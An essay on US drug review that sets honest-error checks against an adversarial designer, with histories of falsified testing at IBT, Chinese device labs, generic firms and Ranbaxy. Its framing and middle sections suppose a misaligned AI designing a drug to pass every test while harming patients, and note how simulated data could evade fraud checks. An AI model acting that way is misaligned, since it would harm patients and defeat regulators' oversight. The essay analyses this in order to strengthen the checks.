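# Drug review under two threat models: honest error and an adversarial designer

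## What drug review checks and what it takes on trust

Drug review is how a government decides whether a company may sell a medicine. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this. The company or other body seeking approval, called the sponsor, studies the drug in the laboratory, in animals and in people. It then sends the FDA an application that gives the results and describes how and where it will make the drug. FDA staff read the application, inspect some of the places the evidence came from, and approve the drug or turn it down.

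Regulators built this process to catch mistakes, optimism and occasional fraud by companies that want to sell a working product. That is a threat model, the computer security term for a description of who might cause a failure, what they want and what they can do. In a different threat model, the designer is an adversary, for example a misaligned AI system (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend) that wants a medicine to pass every test and still hurt the people who take it. The question here is how well the existing checks would work if a designer could do this, and whether any designer could is a separate question.

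The American system grew out of accidents. In 1937 the Massengill Company added a toxic chemical to a drug to improve its flavour, and 106 people died. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring firms to ask permission to market a drug and giving the FDA 60 days to refuse. After thalidomide caused severe deformities in children in several countries, amendments in 1962 removed the deadline, banned sales without FDA approval and required sponsors to show that a drug is effective as well as safe. In *Independent Drug Testing to Ensure Drug Safety and Efficacy*, the law professor Marc Rodwin (2015) rightly describes this history as a long struggle with companies' conflicts of interest. But nobody designed either product to do harm, and Congress could reasonably expect a company that had to test its drug to find out what was wrong with it.

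### From laboratory to pharmacy

Researchers with a promising molecule first try it on chemicals, cells and tissues. The FDA then requires toxicity tests in animals. The sponsor runs these studies itself or pays an outside contract laboratory to run them, and the FDA gets the reports. FDA inspectors visit some of these laboratories, but not many. The agency's *Bioresearch Monitoring (BIMO) Fiscal Year 2024 Metrics* show 44 completed inspections across all its product centres, including 23 for the drug centre.

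Human trials follow in three phases. In Phase I, researchers give the drug to 10 to 100 people to learn whether it is toxic and at what dose. In Phase II, they measure its benefits and risks in 50 to 500 patients. In Phase III, they compare it with a placebo or another treatment in a much larger group, which may still be too small to reveal a rare harm. To keep the hopes of patients and doctors from biasing the results, researchers assign treatments at random, and neither patients nor doctors know who received which treatment until the data have been collected.

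According to Rodwin, the sponsor designs and controls the trials on which the FDA relies. Outside firms or university researchers usually do the work, but the sponsor picks and pays them, and they report to the sponsor, not the FDA. Rodwin's earlier article, *Independent Clinical Trials to Test Drugs* (2012), sets out six ways a country could arrange drug trials, ranging from companies testing their own drugs with little regulation to a government agency running the trials itself. The United States is one step from the company end of that range, with firms conducting the trials and the FDA overseeing them. Since 2007, US law has also required sponsors to register trials publicly.

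A generic drug has a shorter path to approval. Its maker needs a bioequivalence study, which shows that the copy reaches the blood at the same rate and to the same extent as the original. Here too, the sponsor supplies the study. The FDA completed 137 inspections of such studies in fiscal 2024.

The FDA must also assess the factories named in an application. It can send investigators for a pre-approval inspection to check whether the plant is ready to make the drug, whether its practice matches the application and whether its data are sound. It can instead request records and review them remotely, or rely on an earlier inspection by its own staff or a partner agency in Europe. The agency chooses according to risk, so a plant with a good history may not get a new visit.

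Reviewers then work through the application, a job FDA officials described at a workshop reported in the Institute of Medicine's *FDA Regulatory Review* (1999). Reviewers checked that investigators had followed the protocol, the trial's written plan. They compared results between hospitals and over time, looking for inconsistencies. They re-examined judgements such as the cause of a patient's death, and they told field inspectors which sites and data to examine more closely. Clinical and statistical reviewers often spent at least half their time checking whether the data were valid. Inspectors on site compared the numbers in the application with the original patient records and questioned the doctors, but nobody repeated the trial.

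The FDA does turn applications away. Its *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* examined nearly 10,000 applications and supplements that arrived in fiscal 2024 and 2025 and needed a factory assessment. By May 2026, the agency had sent letters to 28% of the applicants saying it could not approve the submission as it stood. Concerns about a factory accounted for 43% of those letters.

After approval, the evidence comes mostly from people who notice something wrong. Manufacturers must report significant quality problems, while patients, doctors and pharmacists may report them voluntarily. The FDA also tests some products itself, but until now it has tested only a periodic sample of generics, which make up about 90% of American prescriptions. In November 2026 it announced it would test more, as Roy (2026) reported in *FDA to Expand Prescription Drug Testing After ProPublica Revealed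 Safety Concerns*. The agency will buy the drugs from pharmacies and wholesalers, so manufacturers cannot choose the sample. It has not said how many drugs it will test or how often.

### How far the inspectors reach

The FDA has no target for the share of trial sites it inspects, and estimates of the actual share are rough. Medical Xpress (2022), reporting an investigation by *The BMJ*, put the number of sites in the hundreds of thousands and the number of inspectors for the whole research-monitoring programme at 89. In fiscal 2024, the agency completed 609 inspections of clinical investigators, the doctors who run trial sites. Even if there were only 200,000 sites, that would be about 0.3% of them.

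This figure understates coverage, since many trials never support an application. The trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials once put the share of investigators inspected at 1% of those listed in new drug applications. A prominent product can get more attention. Before Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine was licensed, FDA inspectors visited 9 of the trial's 153 sites, or about 6%, according to SciTechDaily (2023).

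Inspection coverage has also shrunk. Clinical research inspections peaked in fiscal 2017, according to *FDA Should Evaluate Its Efforts to Recruit and Retain Its Inspection Workforce* (2024) by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Government Executive's *FDA clinical inspections are plummeting due to staffing issues* (2024) reported a 45% fall since then. FDA's *Office of Compliance 2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives a total of a little over 590 for 2025, but that count is not directly comparable because it combines visits and remote assessments of sponsors, research firms, investigators and ethics boards.

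Which sites the FDA inspects matters as much as how many. *A 7-Year Analysis of the U.S. FDA Good Clinical Practice Inspection Outcomes* (McGuire, Sellers and Muldowney, 2025), written by three FDA officials, covers 2,836 routine inspections that the agency made between 2017 and 2023 to support decisions on applications. The agency typically picked only a few sites per application, based on risk, and normally announced the visit beforehand. In the 1990s it favoured the sites that contributed most to the result, usually because they had enrolled the most patients. That rule makes sense for catching honest errors, since a mistake at the biggest hospital does the most damage to the conclusion, but it makes less sense against someone who knows the rule. Because the choice of sites is not random, as the Institute of Medicine workshop acknowledged, nobody can generalise from the inspected sites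 to the rest.

The routine visits find little. In the seven years that McGuire and colleagues studied, 81.2% of them turned up nothing objectionable and 0.3% ended in the worst of the three ratings, "official action indicated". The officials add that most of the worst ratings come from a separate class of inspection, which normally comes without warning and starts when a complaint or some other sign of trouble has already raised suspicion.

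Even then, suspicions do not always reach the FDA. Participants at the Institute of Medicine workshop heard about six investigators in cases of serious misconduct, one of whom had worked on 91 applications for 47 sponsors. Adequate monitoring by the sponsors should have caught most of the violations, but none of the sponsors had reported them to the FDA.

Factories get closer attention. At the end of fiscal 2025, the FDA counted 5,953 sites making drugs for the American market, more than a quarter of which produce only medical gases. During the year, its staff and partner agencies carried out 1,309 inspections, about one for every five sites. Of these inspections, 18% ended in the worst rating, compared with 0.3% for trials. The comparison isn't quite fair because the factory figure includes visits prompted by complaints, but the gap is so wide that this probably doesn't explain all of it.

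Visits before approval are scarcer. The FDA made 306 inspections to support decisions on applications in fiscal 2024 and 156 in fiscal 2025, according to the FY 2024 and FY 2025 editions of its *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments*. It supplemented the 2025 visits with 141 reviews of factory records and 69 inspections by partner agencies. Over the two years, the FDA made about one visit for every 21 submissions that needed a factory assessment, although a visit can serve more than one submission. The GAO found that the loss of experienced investigators was already affecting the agency's ability to meet its inspection goals. But RAPS reported in *FDA unannounced foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026* that, according to an FDA official, the agency made more unannounced inspections in those countries in fiscal 2026 than the year before.

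The FDA takes a good deal on trust. It assumes that the records from places it did not visit are true, and that true records are a fair guide to what the drug will do in patients. Inspections help check the first assumption but hardly check the second, which needs little checking if all mistakes are honest.

### Murphy's computer and Satan's computer

Ross Anderson and Roger Needham (1995) distinguished between honest error and an adversary in *Programming Satan's computer*, a paper on cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages by which machines verify each other's identity. Researchers routinely found flaws in well-known protocols years after publication, even though a protocol may have only two to five messages. Protocols were hard to get right because a hostile opponent could alter messages at will. It was like programming a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously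 wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". They called this Satan's computer, as opposed to Murphy's, after the law that anything that can go wrong will.

Bruce Schneier's 2001 foreword to Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering* contrasts reliable programs with secure ones. A reliable program has to survive random faults, and engineers know a great deal about how to write one. A secure program has to survive an intelligent enemy who looks for the worst failure and triggers it repeatedly. Skill at writing reliable programs does not carry over to writing secure ones, because only an enemy can study the defences.

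Most of drug review guards against honest error, though some of it also guards against lying. Separating four actors, of whom only the last is an adversarial designer, helps show how far these protections extend.

An honest error is an unintended flaw that nobody shaped to escape the tests. Massengill's toxic ingredient was one. Any competent test for the right property has a fair chance of finding it.

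A self-interested sponsor makes choices that favor approval and profit but does not want to harm patients. Rodwin cites documented cases in which physicians running studies for drug companies deliberately gave the competing drug incorrectly, so that the company's own drug looked better. Every measurement in such a trial can be accurate even though the comparison is distorted. A reviewer who knows how doctors normally use the competing drug may spot the distortion.

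A falsifier lies about test results, usually to save money or time, as the Indian generic manufacturer Ranbaxy did. The drug may be good or bad, and the falsifier may not know which.

An adversarial designer builds the product to pass the known tests and still cause harm, so they do not need to lie about any measurements.

A falsifier's records disagree with the facts, so anyone who can get at the facts has a way to detect the fraud. An inspector can compare the application with the patient files, and a laboratory can buy the drug in a pharmacy and run the test again. With an adversarial designer, the records and the facts agree, so the inspector finds a trial that went exactly as the protocol required, and the second laboratory gets the same pass as the first. Rodwin's remedy, to take trials away from the sponsor and give them to independent researchers, is a good one for self-interest and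 fraud. But it was never meant for a product about which true data mislead, and the independent researchers would only get the same reassuring numbers.

The designer and the sponsor may also be different parties. If a company used an AI system to design a drug, its scientists could test the drug carefully, report everything and sincerely believe in it. That would remove one of the better sources of warning, complaints from insiders. Complaints lead to most of the worst findings in trials, but insiders can only complain if they notice that something is wrong.

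FDA officials in the 1990s considered deliberate wrongdoing but thought it rare. At the Institute of Medicine workshop, one said that no more than 1 to 3% of inspections a year found scientific misconduct, and another said that sanctions were uncommon because few people or organisations deliberately broke the rules. They may well have been right, but the figure includes only misconduct that inspectors detected, at sites they had not chosen at random. Because it counts only rule-breaking, it would also exclude a designer who complied with every rule.

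### What a pass is worth

A small calculation shows how much depends on the choice of threat model. Suppose that 1% of new products hide a serious harm, that each test catches 90% of the harmful ones, and that no test ever rejects a sound product. Start with 100,000 products, of which 1,000 are harmful. The first test removes 900 of those and leaves 100 among 99,100 that pass, or about 0.1%. A second independent test leaves 10. After a third, one harmful product remains among 99,001, which is about 0.001%. In general, if p is the share of harmful products at the start and m is the chance that a test misses one, the share among products that have passed n tests is

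p × mⁿ / (p × mⁿ + 1 − p).

When m is 0.1, each further test cuts the risk about tenfold, which is why a long series of checks is so reassuring.

Now suppose that someone built the same 1,000 products to pass all three tests. For these products m is 1, so the formula returns p for any n. About 1% of the products that pass are harmful, the same share as before testing. Adding more tests doesn't change that share if the designer prepared for those kinds of test.

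A mixture is more realistic than either extreme. The middle column below shows a case where an adversarial designer made 100 of the 1,000 harmful products and the other 900 are honest errors.

| Tests passed | Harmful share if all flaws are honest errors | If one harmful product in ten was built to pass | If all were built to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 0.10% | 0.19% | 1% |
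| 2 | 0.010% | 0.11% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.0010% | 0.10% | 1% |

In the mixed case, the tests screen out most of the honest errors, and after that more testing barely lowers the risk. After three tests, nearly every harmful product that remains was designed to be harmful, and the risk is about a hundred times what the regulator would calculate from the tests' record.

An adversarial designer breaks the assumption that flaws are independent of the tests. The 90% figure describes how often a test catches flaws that arose without regard to it in a given population of products. It may not hold for products that somebody designed with the test in mind. The calculation for honest error also assumes that the tests are independent of one another, which can be false even when nobody is trying to defeat them. If all three tests have the same blind spot, so that the 100 products that get past the first also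 get past the others, the share stays at 0.1% and the second and third tests add nothing. Engineers commonly worry about shared blind spots, and people who design tests try to avoid them by measuring the same thing in different ways, but an adversarial designer would look for any that remained.

The example also makes the strong assumption that the adversary always succeeds. If the designer's harmful products got past each test only half the time, independently, 125 of the 1,000 would survive three tests, and their share would be about 0.13%. That is far worse than honest error but much better than no testing. The value of a known test therefore depends on how well the designer can predict its result, and a test the designer did not foresee keeps its full value. If such a test caught 90% of the products built to pass the other three, it would cut their share from 1% to about 0.1%.

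## Falsified laboratory results, from Industrial Bio-Test to 2026

American regulators learned much of what they know about falsifiers from one company, Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT). Joseph Calandra founded it in Northbrook, Illinois, in 1953. IBT tested drugs and chemicals on animals, and its clients included the companies that made them and the FDA. It ran about 22,000 toxicology studies, 35% to 40% of all those done in private American laboratories, according to *“Ashamed” to Put His Name to It* (Rosner and Markowitz, 2023).

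In June 1976 two FDA scientists, Adrian Gross and Manfred Hein, went to IBT to examine its records on naproxen, an arthritis drug the agency had approved in March. The sponsor, Syntex, had submitted a 22-month IBT study of 160 rats, the only long-term study of the drug in rodents. The U.S. Senate's *Preclinical and Clinical Testing by the Pharmaceutical Industry, 1977* (1977), the record of a hearing, reprints their findings. The two men saw within half a day that something was badly wrong, though they needed several weeks to work through the papers.

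Some rats had weights recorded long after they had died. One control rat died on 26 October 1970, but its weight was recorded on 4 February 1971 and on 12 later occasions. Other rats were recorded as dying more than once, usually with different post-mortem findings each time. One rat's recorded weight was 555 grams in mid-July 1971, 370 grams eleven days later and 590 grams thirteen days after that. Gross and Hein thought that staff had probably failed to mark the animals properly and had mixed them up between cages. Such carelessness would ruin a study as thoroughly as forgery, because nobody could tell which rats had taken the drug.

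Other problems were harder to excuse. IBT's report described blood tests for which the laboratory could not produce any original records. The plan called for about 100 weighings, but IBT had records of only 32. The report still gave average weights for the missing weeks, and its averages for the other weeks did not match the surviving records. At eight weeks, the male control rats averaged 401 grams in the original records and 321 grams in the report. Males on the highest dose averaged 12 grams less than the controls in the records but 19 grams more in the report. This reversal matters because poor weight gain is a common sign of toxicity, although by week 12 the difference between the groups had almost vanished in both versions.

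Gross and Hein wrote that nobody reading the report at Syntex or the FDA could have noticed any of this, because the report gave neither individual weights nor any measure of their variation. But Syntex could have asked to see the records. The head of the FDA's drug bureau told the company he was disappointed that it had not tried to audit such a crucial study.

### Where the numbers came from

In a study of PCBs, a family of industrial chemicals made by IBT's largest customer, Monsanto, the laboratory did not weigh the animals at some of the required intervals. Philip Smith, an assistant toxicologist at IBT, later testified that he watched his superior, Paul Wright, invent the missing weights "out of his head".

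Rosner and Markowitz found that in 1975 IBT sent Monsanto a draft that called one PCB product "slightly tumorigenic". A Monsanto manager asked for "does not appear to be carcinogenic" instead, and Calandra agreed. The two historians have served as expert witnesses against Monsanto, but they are quoting the company's own correspondence.

The Amicus Journal's *Faking it* (1983) uses Smith's grand jury testimony to describe IBT's tests of two pesticides. So many mice died during the tests that Wright ordered 1,000 replacements and told a technician to leave them out of his records. Wright also gave Smith a table for the report that showed almost no early deaths. A Canadian regulator became suspicious and asked for the complete raw data. In response, Smith spent more than half his working time for four or five months forging records to match the false table. The Canadians and the US Environmental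 Protection Agency (EPA) accepted the forged records.

Scientists from the FDA, the EPA, Canada and Sweden began auditing IBT's studies in 1979. They found that companies had used more than 10,000 of them to register products in the United States. They regarded nearly 2,000 as primary research, most of it on insecticides and herbicides, and judged the vast majority invalid. A federal grand jury indicted Calandra, Wright and two other managers in 1981. A court in Chicago convicted all but Calandra in 1983.

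An invalid study did not mean a harmful product. After reviewing IBT's data on 113 pesticides, Canada outlawed six and severely restricted another. When the maker of the two pesticides in Smith's story repeated the mouse studies, EPA toxicologists found the new results satisfactory. Naproxen is still a common painkiller. Repeating the tests was a good remedy because IBT does not seem to have known or much cared which products were dangerous, and any competent laboratory could find out.

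### Good Laboratory Practice

The FDA responded with Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), a rule on how laboratories must run and document safety studies. It took effect in June 1979 and covers laboratory and animal safety studies that a sponsor plans to submit to the agency. Early exploratory studies are exempt.

Much of the rule seems written in response to Gross and Hein. Staff at IBT had seldom signed or dated their entries. GLP requires laboratory staff to record data directly, promptly and legibly in ink, and to sign and date each entry when they make it. The laboratory must keep these raw data so that an outsider can reconstruct the study. A named study director is the "single point of study control" and is responsible for the study's conduct, interpretation and final report, which must describe anything that may have affected the quality of the data. A quality assurance unit, whose members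 do not work on the study, inspects it at intervals. FDA investigators may visit the laboratory and examine the records.

Complying with the Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) rule was expensive. According to the FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations Management Briefings* (1979), the president of a large contract laboratory said that the price of a long-term rat study had risen from about $80,000 to nearly $250,000 in three years. He blamed GLP for half of the increase, so by his estimate compliance added about as much as a whole study had cost before.

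However, the study director and the quality unit both work for the laboratory, and the FDA does not routinely see what the unit finds. The sponsor has ultimate responsibility for a study it pays for. But the FDA told companies in 1979 that if a contract laboratory had a working quality unit, the sponsor should make sure the laboratory's staff and procedures were adequate and review the final report, but need not audit it. The remaining check is inspection by the FDA, whose inspectors visit few laboratories.

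GLP lets an outsider reconstruct a study, but only from what the laboratory recorded. A signed entry shows who recorded a guinea pig's weight as 320 grams and on what date, but the inspector has to trust that an animal was actually weighed. The rule did not end falsification. In 1991 the EPA announced an investigation of Craven Laboratories in Texas, which became the first chemical testing laboratory in the country to face charges after GLP took effect.

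### Copied guinea pigs

The newest cases involve medical devices. Device makers must show that their materials do not poison or irritate the body, and many pay outside laboratories to test the materials on animals and cells. In February 2024 the FDA warned the industry that a growing number of these laboratories were supplying data that were "fabricated, duplicated from other device submissions, or otherwise unreliable" (RAPS, *FDA warns industry about potential data integrity*).

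That September the agency sent warning letters to two Chinese laboratories, Mid-Link in Tianjin and SDWH in Suzhou. Different groups of guinea pigs tested at Mid-Link on different dates had identical sets of starting weights, according to a letter quoted in *FDA admonishes Chinese device testing lab for falsified studies, copied data* (Mezher, 2025). Tests on cells also gave identical or nearly identical results on different dates. In May 2025 the FDA announced that it would reject data from all studies at both laboratories until they had dealt with the problem. Medical Device Network reported that the agency also planned to review earlier submissions that used data from the laboratories it had warned.

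A third Chinese laboratory, CCIC Huatongwei in Suzhou, received the same treatment in June 2026. According to Lachman Consultants, the FDA's latest notice on the subject is dated 25 June and includes three letters, one for each laboratory. The problem may extend beyond China. Covington's *Quarterly Medical Device Warning Letters Update* (2026) lists a warning letter to a laboratory in India in late 2025 for alleged GLP breaches.

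The FDA's (2026) 51-page letter to CCIC Huatongwei sets out the laboratory's explanations and the agency's replies. Four of the exchanges went roughly as follows.

| What the FDA found | The laboratory's explanation | The FDA's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Guinea pigs in different studies had the same weights before and after treatment, and sometimes the same identification number | Similar animals had grown up in similar conditions, or had perhaps received poor care | Animals vary even in the same conditions, and poor care would make them vary more |
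| In seven implant studies, with 84 rabbits and 560 implantation sites, staff recorded nothing abnormal | Technicians recorded only signs that they attributed to the device | They should have recorded every sign and judged its cause afterwards |
| Tissue scores were identical in several implant studies | The scoring standard was vague, and the pathologist had resigned | A vague standard does not explain identical scores, and the study director had signed them too |
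| Handwritten records were identical across studies, down to the slash marks | Staff had photocopied signed and dated blank forms to save time | This breaks the rule on recording data as they arise, and the identical marks indicate falsification |

The laboratory had the written procedures, study directors, quality unit and signatures that GLP requires. Study directors' signatures were among the marks on the photocopied records. To support its explanations, the laboratory submitted certificates about its animals and their housing. Three of these came from SDWH, whose data the FDA was already rejecting.

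The FDA concluded that it had no reason to believe any data from the laboratory and rejected all of it, without trying to establish exactly which numbers were copied and which were invented. A 1991 policy on fraud similarly allows the agency to set aside a drug company's applications.

### Finding fabrication in the numbers

The FDA reached its verdict on Mid-Link "based on data analysis", according to the agency's *Notification of Data Integrity*. Such analysis was impossible with IBT's naproxen report because it contained only averages. The device laboratories reported each animal's weight, and the FDA could compare reports from different sponsors. A sponsor normally sees only its own study and cannot tell that another company has received the same guinea pig data.

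Two animals can weigh the same by chance, so an analyst has to work out how many matches to expect. CCIC Huatongwei said that its guinea pigs started at 300 to 330 grams. Suppose, for simplicity, that each then gained 50 to 80 grams, that staff recorded whole grams, and that every value in both ranges was equally likely. There are then 31 × 31 = 961 combinations of starting and final weight, so two animals have a 1 in 961 chance of matching on both. Two reports with 15 animals each allow 15 × 15 = 225 comparisons and should share 225/961, or about 0.23, matches on average.

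The FDA had received more than a hundred of the laboratory's guinea pig reports. A hundred reports make 4,950 pairs of reports, and chance alone would then produce about 1,160 matches, so a single match proves nothing. Ten matches between the same two reports are a different matter. The Poisson formula for the chance of k rare events, when λ is the number expected, is

e^(−λ) × λᵏ / k!

With λ = 0.23 and k = 10, the probability is about one in ten trillion. Real weights cluster more closely than the weights in this example, so an analyst would need a realistic distribution of weights to estimate it for an actual case.

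Too little variation is another sign. Group averages vary less than individual values, by a factor of √n for groups of n. If the weight gains of individual guinea pigs had a standard deviation (a measure of their typical distance from the average) of 10 grams, the average gains of groups of 15 would still have a standard deviation of 10/√15, or about 2.6 grams. CCIC Huatongwei's average gains all lay between 64.0 and 64.7 grams. They were also 36% to 68% lower than expected for healthy guinea pigs, yet the staff had noted no sign of illness. In other studies, every mouse gained weight at every weighing, and far more steadily than living animals do. The laboratory submitted corrected data for one of these studies, but the weight gains in those data were just as steady.

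Gross and Hein had used the same rule about averages fifty years earlier. IBT's report implied that its urine results were averages from five rats of each sex per group, but the laboratory notes showed ten, so the averages would fluctuate less than a reader expected, by a factor of √2. IBT's weights had the opposite problem from CCIC Huatongwei's. They varied far too much, as one would expect when rats are mixed up, whereas copied or invented figures tend to vary too little.

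The method also works for bioequivalence studies. Each volunteer gives a series of blood samples after taking the drug, and the drug's concentration follows a curve that rises and then falls. The curve's height and timing depend on the volunteer's body, so near-identical curves from two people are as suspicious as two guinea pigs with the same weights. The FDA has required companies either to repeat doubtful studies at a different contract laboratory or to justify relying on them, according to Lachman Consultants' *Two Chinese Testing Labs Come Under Serious FDA Scrutiny* (2025). Repeating the study is a much better check because the second laboratory has to measure new blood samples.

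### A forger who can simulate

These signs mostly result from haste. Copying a column of weights takes a minute, and people who invent numbers tend to make them too tidy. A forger with software that produces realistic data could avoid both. The simulated animals could differ from one another, vary as much as real ones and occasionally fall ill, so a search for duplicates or low variation would find little. Anyone can also learn from the FDA's published letters what exposed the three laboratories.

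Smith's mortality records at IBT satisfied two governments because he had carefully made them consistent, and they took him months only because he did the work by hand. Statistical checks would still be of some use, since a simulation reproduces only the patterns its author thought of, and an analyst may look for others. But it is hard to predict how much protection that gives, and a clean result would be weaker evidence of honesty than it is today.

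Physical traces are harder to fake. A real study uses up animals, feed and working hours, and leaves tissue and blood behind. While writing the naproxen report, Smith could not find the final blood and urine results. He and the manager of the clinical laboratory searched the freezer for samples, then the slide files, the schedules and the records of staff time. They found nothing and concluded that nobody had done the tests. An inspector can do the same search today, and can also ask the animal supplier for its copy of the invoice. A regulator that buys the finished product and tests it does not have to rely on the sponsor's records.

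None of these checks would catch an adversarial designer, who has no need to fake the study.

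## Ranbaxy: false data about real drugs

Good Laboratory Practice dealt with laboratories that invented results. In the 1980s, some American makers of generic drugs got false results from laboratories that measured accurately. A generic has to match the original drug in a bioequivalence study, so these companies sent the laboratories the original instead of their own product. Vitarine, a New Jersey company, put SmithKline's drug Dyazide inside its own capsules and sent them to a contract laboratory as its copy. Bolar, another generic firm, did the same. In Lachman Consultants' *With John Dingell's Departure from Congress Maybe It Is Time to Reflect* (2014), a former FDA official called Bolar's switch "the greatest affront to the approval process".

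A laboratory may notice such a switch but has little power to act on it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *2nd Generic Drug-Switching Case Reported*, the contract laboratory PharmaKinetics told Bolar in a 1982 letter that it doubted the identity of some tablets. Bolar sent new tablets that looked legitimate, the testing went ahead, and the FDA approved the drug. The agency found the letter years later, during a criminal investigation.

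The companies also tampered with the capsules left over from studies, because these were evidence too. Pink Sheet's *Bolar Vitarine and Execs Raisfeld and Jordan Indicted* reports that two men switched Bolar's samples at PharmaKinetics just before FDA investigators visited in June 1989, and that a former executive of the laboratory pleaded guilty to letting them do it. In July, an FDA investigator asked a third company, Par, for a sample from a bioequivalence study and received one from current production instead, according to Generics Bulletin's *Par's Generic Version of Maxzide Recalled July 24 Due to Sample Switch*.

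A competitor, the generic firm Mylan, started the inquiry that exposed all this. Mylan suspected that an FDA official was responsible for irregularities in the handling of its applications. According to the trade publication Pink Sheet, Mylan hired private detectives, who obtained photographs and documents suggesting that other generic firms were giving him valuable gifts. Mylan took the evidence to a congressional subcommittee in June 1988. By July 1991, investigators had found that four FDA employees had taken illegal gratuities and that eleven companies had falsified data.

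### The 1991 fraud policy

The FDA set out its response in *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities; Final Policy* (1991), a directive to its own managers. If a company's misconduct raises a significant question about its data, the agency carries out a validity assessment to check whether it can rely on the data before it considers what they show about the drug. It normally suspends the scientific review until the assessment is finished.

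If the FDA finds fraudulent data that make an application unreliable, it ordinarily refuses the application or moves to withdraw the approval. The company then has to file a new application instead of sending better data for the old one. The new application must identify what was false in the old one, and the chief executive or another top official must certify that the new one is true. The FDA also expects the company to remove the people involved from authority, bring in outside consultants to look for more fraud, and commit in writing to a plan of correction. Inspectors then return to look for positive evidence that the data are reliable.

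Some companies objected that fraud in one application was no reason to hold up the others. The FDA replied that every company that had given illegal gratuities to FDA staff had also sent it fraudulent submissions, and that in most cases where it found fraud or discrepancies in one application, it later found them in others. This is a good argument because if the problems come from the way a company works, its applications are not independent, and finding problems in one makes problems in the others more likely.

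In response to other commenters, the agency said it would use an assessment only where there was "a pattern or practice of wrongful conduct". It does not have to prove intent, since careless data may be as unreliable as forged data. But the rule implies that without such a pattern the FDA takes the data as true and proceeds directly to scientific review. *Dirty medicine* (Eban, 2013), an investigation of Ranbaxy, quotes Gary Buehler, who ran the FDA's generic drug office for ten years, as saying in 2009 that the system depended on ethical applicants and that otherwise "the whole house of cards will fall down".

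One commenter pointed out that the policy also gave companies no incentive to report fraud they found in their own files if they thought the FDA was unlikely to find it. The agency agreed that this was important but said it belonged in a broader policy on penalties.

The FDA has seldom gone as far as the policy allows. Its *Application Integrity Policy List*, last revised in December 2021, names only eleven firms, five of which are out of business. Four of the eleven, including Ranbaxy, are on the drug centre's part of the list.

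### What Ranbaxy falsified

Ranbaxy was India's largest drug maker and the first foreign company to sell generics in the United States. Eban based her account on more than 1,000 confidential company documents, along with FDA files, court records and interviews. Her account begins in 2004, when the World Health Organization (WHO) inspected Vimta, a contract laboratory that had tested Ranbaxy's AIDS drugs. Results from different patients were identical, and many of the patients did not seem to exist, according to an extract from Eban's later book in The Week's *Capping a scandal* (2019). Vimta told Eban that it had carried out its studies as required and had not meant them for submission outside India.

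Rajinder Kumar, Ranbaxy's new head of research, then asked a manager named Dinesh Thakur to check the company's whole portfolio. Thakur's staff compared the company's manufacturing data with what it had told regulators around the world. After ten days, they had enough for a first report to the chief executive. Ranbaxy had won approval for 163 products in Brazil since 2000 and had fully and accurately tested eight of them.

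Late that year Kumar told a board committee that the company had fabricated some of the data for more than 200 products in more than 40 countries. He proposed withdrawing the suspect drugs, repeating the tests and informing regulators. He later said the directors gave him no support. He resigned within two days. Thakur left the following April, after the company accused him of misusing his office computer, an accusation he denied.

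Much of the US case concerned stability tests, which measure how a drug's quality changes over time at a set temperature and humidity. Companies use the results to set expiry dates. According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty*, the company eventually admitted that it tested batches of four antibiotic products weeks or months after the dates it gave the FDA. It also admitted that it ran tests on the same day, or within a few days of each other, when they should have been months apart, and that it kept samples awaiting tests in a refrigerator for unknown periods instead of in an approved stability chamber.

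For example, suppose a drug loses 1% of its original strength each month and expires when it falls below 90%. Tests at three, six and nine months would give 97%, 94% and 91%, so the drug will fall below the limit after ten months. If technicians instead test all three samples on one day, they get the same figure three times, say 97%. Once they record the three scheduled dates next to these results, the drug appears to have stopped deteriorating. Every measurement may be accurate, but the dates are false, and an FDA chemist who reads the report has no way to tell.

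The US government found that Ranbaxy had backdated tests and submitted results for samples that did not exist, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Files Consent Decree for Permanent Injunction Against Pharmaceutical Ranbaxy Laboratories*.

After the earlier scandal, the FDA began to require generic companies to make three large trial batches and to have an independent firm run the bioequivalence study. According to Eban's sources, Ranbaxy sometimes evaded these rules by testing small research batches and describing them as large ones, or by using the brand-name drug in place of its own, as Vitarine and Bolar had done.

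Kathy Spreen, a physician in Ranbaxy's American office, became suspicious when she saw that the concentration curve for the company's diabetes drug in patients' blood almost exactly matched the curve for the original. A month later she saw the same thing with an acne drug. Such a match could mean that Ranbaxy had tested the original against itself or made up the figures. Spreen asked for the underlying data, which her colleagues in India kept promising but never sent.

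### Three years from tip to import ban

In August 2005 Thakur wrote to regulators in several countries under a false name and got no reply. He then wrote to the head of the FDA, and an official arranged a call. Ten days after the call, the FDA announced that it had approved another Ranbaxy AIDS drug, this one for children. The official told Thakur that only proof of fraud could reverse the decision.

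FDA inspectors visited Ranbaxy's plant at Paonta Sahib in northern India in December 2004 and found nothing wrong. They returned in February 2006 with Thakur's information. The agency had given the company almost three months' notice, as it usually did abroad, and Thakur had warned that senior managers were at the plants producing documents for the visit. Within five days, the inspectors still found that staff routinely discarded raw data, that a written procedure allowed them to, and that the stability chambers held stray samples with no record of what they were or when they had gone in.

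The two visits were fourteen months apart, and the main difference between them was that the second team knew where to look. Probably little of the trouble was new, because consultants Ranbaxy had hired to audit the two plants had already reported violations in 2003. Some of it may have been, since Ranbaxy had moved production for the American market from its Dewas plant to Paonta Sahib between the visits.

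The inspectors also took samples of Sotret, the acne drug whose data had worried Spreen. The FDA's laboratory found them below strength before their expiry date, according to Pink Sheet's *Ranbaxy Stability Testing System Draws FDA GMP Warning Letter* (2006). This was the only check that did not rely on anyone's records or word. Ranbaxy blamed the FDA's test method. It later admitted that it had known since January 2003 that a batch of Sotret had failed a stability test, and that it had kept distributing the batch in the United States for another 13 months.

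In June 2006 the FDA said it would not consider new applications for drugs made at Paonta Sahib until the company had corrected the problems, but drugs already on sale stayed on the market. Criminal investigators searched Ranbaxy's American headquarters in February 2007. It took the FDA until 16 September 2008, 37 months after Thakur's first message, to block imports of about 30 drugs from Paonta Sahib and Dewas. It had approved 11 of them during those 37 months.

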